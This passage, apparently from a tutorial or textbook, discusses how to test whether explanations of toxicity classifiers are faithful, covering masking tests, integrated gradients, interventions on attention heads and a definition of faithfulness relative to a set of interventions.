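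Another piece of evidence for the salience method comes from 200 misclassified comments that Ebert and colleagues examined. They could not explain 28 of the predictions from the text, so they looked up training comments with similar salience scores. These suggested a reason for the error in 22 of the 28 cases, and the same search with PMI suggested a reason in 20. The researchers themselves decided what counted as a good reason, which they acknowledge is subjective. This evidence is weaker as a result, since it shows that the explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful.

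Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using the correct labels to test faithfulness, because an explanation should also work for wrong predictions. A masking test that used only comments annotators had labelled toxic would leave out the harmless comment about Kobe. A developer could avoid this by masking words in every comment that the classifier labels toxic.

Jacovi and Goldberg think any explanation is unlikely to be perfectly faithful, because it simplifies the model and so loses information. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. For example, the salience list might be faithful enough for short comments with one swear word and much less so for sarcasm.

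### High drops from explicit words

A method can also score well on a masking test by finding the obvious words and missing the others. *DMDIntel* reports this for integrated gradients on HateXplain, a dataset of posts, some of them hateful. The researchers fine-tuned three language models to classify the posts and replaced the highest-ranked tokens with blank spaces. They also had the language model GPT-4.1 choose the important words, and measured recall, the share of those words that each method ranked in its top ten.

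Besides integrated gradients, the table includes two methods that analyse the models' internal states. One uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which these states vary most. DMDIntel, the new method, looks for patterns in how the states change from one token to the next.

| Model | Drop in confidence: integrated gradients | PCA | DMDIntel | Recall: integrated gradients | PCA | DMDIntel |
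|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The researchers conclude that integrated gradients produces large drops in probability by picking out explicit target words, but overlooks words that matter in context. For example, one hateful post in the dataset blames refugees for "sucking up all the oxygen". GPT-4.1 listed "fault", "sucking" and "oxygen" as important, although none of these words is hateful by itself.

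The figures only partly support this conclusion. Integrated gradients had the largest drop with Qwen but the smallest with Mistral, and its recall was never far below DMDIntel's. In addition, recall measures agreement with GPT-4.1's choice of important words. If a classifier's output depends on "refugees" but not on "oxygen", a faithful explanation should leave "oxygen" out.

Masking a few explicit words can produce a large drop in probability even if the classifier also uses many others. Every word on Ebert and colleagues' salience list is an insult or a swear word. The drop of 0.34 from masking them shows that these words matter, but not that the list includes most of what the classifier uses.

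### The same drop from different mechanisms

A large drop in probability when a word is masked may suggest that the network contains a detector for that word. The original and masked comments differ only in that word, so the whole effect must start at its position. If the effect also appears in hundreds of comments, a component that responds to the word seems the simplest explanation.

But different mechanisms can produce the same drop. Consider three invented classifiers:

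- **Classifier A** adds 4 to the log-odds of "toxic" whenever a comment contains "idiot".
- **Classifier B** adds 4 whenever a comment insults the person it addresses, whatever the insult.
- **Classifier C** gives the same predictions as A, but two parts of its network detect "idiot", and either part alone can add the full 4.

Masking "idiot" in "Stop editing this page, you idiot" lowers the log-odds by 4 in all three models. The sentence "I felt like an idiot" separates A from B, because A responds to it and B does not. No change to the text can separate A from C, since their predictions are always the same. A and C also show that models with the same predictions can reason in different ways.

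Among the test comments that mention "gay", Ebert and colleagues found groups of non-toxic comments in which words such as "homosexual" and "LGBT" were also among the five most salient tokens. This hints that their classifier does more than detect single words, and that it may treat "gay" differently when the comment discusses sexuality in neutral terms. Grad-L2 scores cannot confirm this because they have no sign.

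### Changing the network instead of the text

To find the mechanism, researchers have to look inside the network. One option is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as toxicity, from the output of one component. An accurate probe shows that the component contains the information, but the network may not use it.

In an intervention, a developer changes the component's output and measures the effect on the prediction. For a masking test, the developer could run the classifier on the original and masked versions of a comment, then copy one component's output from the masked run into the original run. If masking "idiot" lowers the log-odds from 2.9 to −0.8 and copying this output lowers them to 1.0, the component carries about half of the effect. As with masking, the result may be misleading, because mixing two runs may put the network in a state it never reaches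 with normal text.

In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of choosing components in language models that generate text. They chose attention heads, which pass information between tokens, either by the accuracy of a probe for toxicity or by an estimate of how necessary and sufficient each head's output was for toxicity. While the model wrote, they shifted the chosen heads' outputs towards their average values for non-toxic text. A toxicity classifier then scored the generated text from 0 to 1. The table shows the averages over four models.

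| Source of the test sentences | No intervention | Heads chosen by probe | Heads chosen by estimated causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Implicit Hate | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| ParaDetox | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The heads chosen by estimated causal effect gave lower toxicity than the heads chosen by the probe in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. However, the probe's heads achieved about two thirds of that reduction, so the model often uses the information that a probe finds. Human raters ranked the methods in the same order, but the two ways of choosing heads differed by only about one text in 60.

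The word "causal" also needs some care here, because Wang and colleagues chose the heads using effects estimated from recorded outputs, without changing each head and observing the result. Their statistical model was meant to account for influences that the heads share, such as the topic, but they do not claim to have fully identified the causes of toxic text. Even a head that clearly affects toxicity need not detect any particular word.

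The study shows what a similar experiment on a toxicity classifier would need. Ebert and colleagues changed only the text, so their results fit a classifier that detects each word separately, one that represents insults in general, or one that does both.

### Faithful with respect to which changes

These difficulties arise partly because "faithful" does not specify which changes an explanation should predict. In their 2026 paper on Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues therefore define faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance ξ. An explanation is faithful if it meets two conditions:

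1. **Agreement:** for every intervention in the set, the change that the explanation predicts differs from the observed change by at most ξ.
2. **Validity:** the model's training included the kind of altered input or internal state that the interventions produce.

In the masking experiment, each change in the set replaces every occurrence of one listed word with mask tokens. The salience list does not meet the agreement condition because Grad-L2 scores predict, at most, which words should have larger drops than others, not how large any drop should be. The approximation g · (x − m) does predict the size of a drop, so a developer could test it. If it predicted 1.5 for a word and the log-odds fell by 3.8, the error of 2.3 would be far outside a tolerance of 0.5.

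The experiment also fails the validity condition if only fine-tuning counts as training, because masks appeared only in pretraining. Replacing insults with ordinary words comes closer to meeting the condition because the altered comments resemble the training data.

An explanation can be faithful for one set of changes and fail for another. In the earlier example with two equally strong insults, each insult's score of 0.086 exactly predicts the drop in probability from masking it alone. Adding the scores predicts a drop of 0.17 from masking both, but the actual drop was 0.94. Good predictions for masked words also do not carry over to changes to the model's internal components.

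The definition doesn't prevent a developer from choosing an easy set of changes. Leave-one-out scores always predict the effect of removing one word, even with a tolerance of zero, because they measure that effect directly. The developer has to base the choice on how people will use the classifier. If a site expects its users to disguise insults, the set should include spellings such as "id1ot". If the concern is how the site treats gay users, the set should include replacing "gay" with "straight" in harmless comments.
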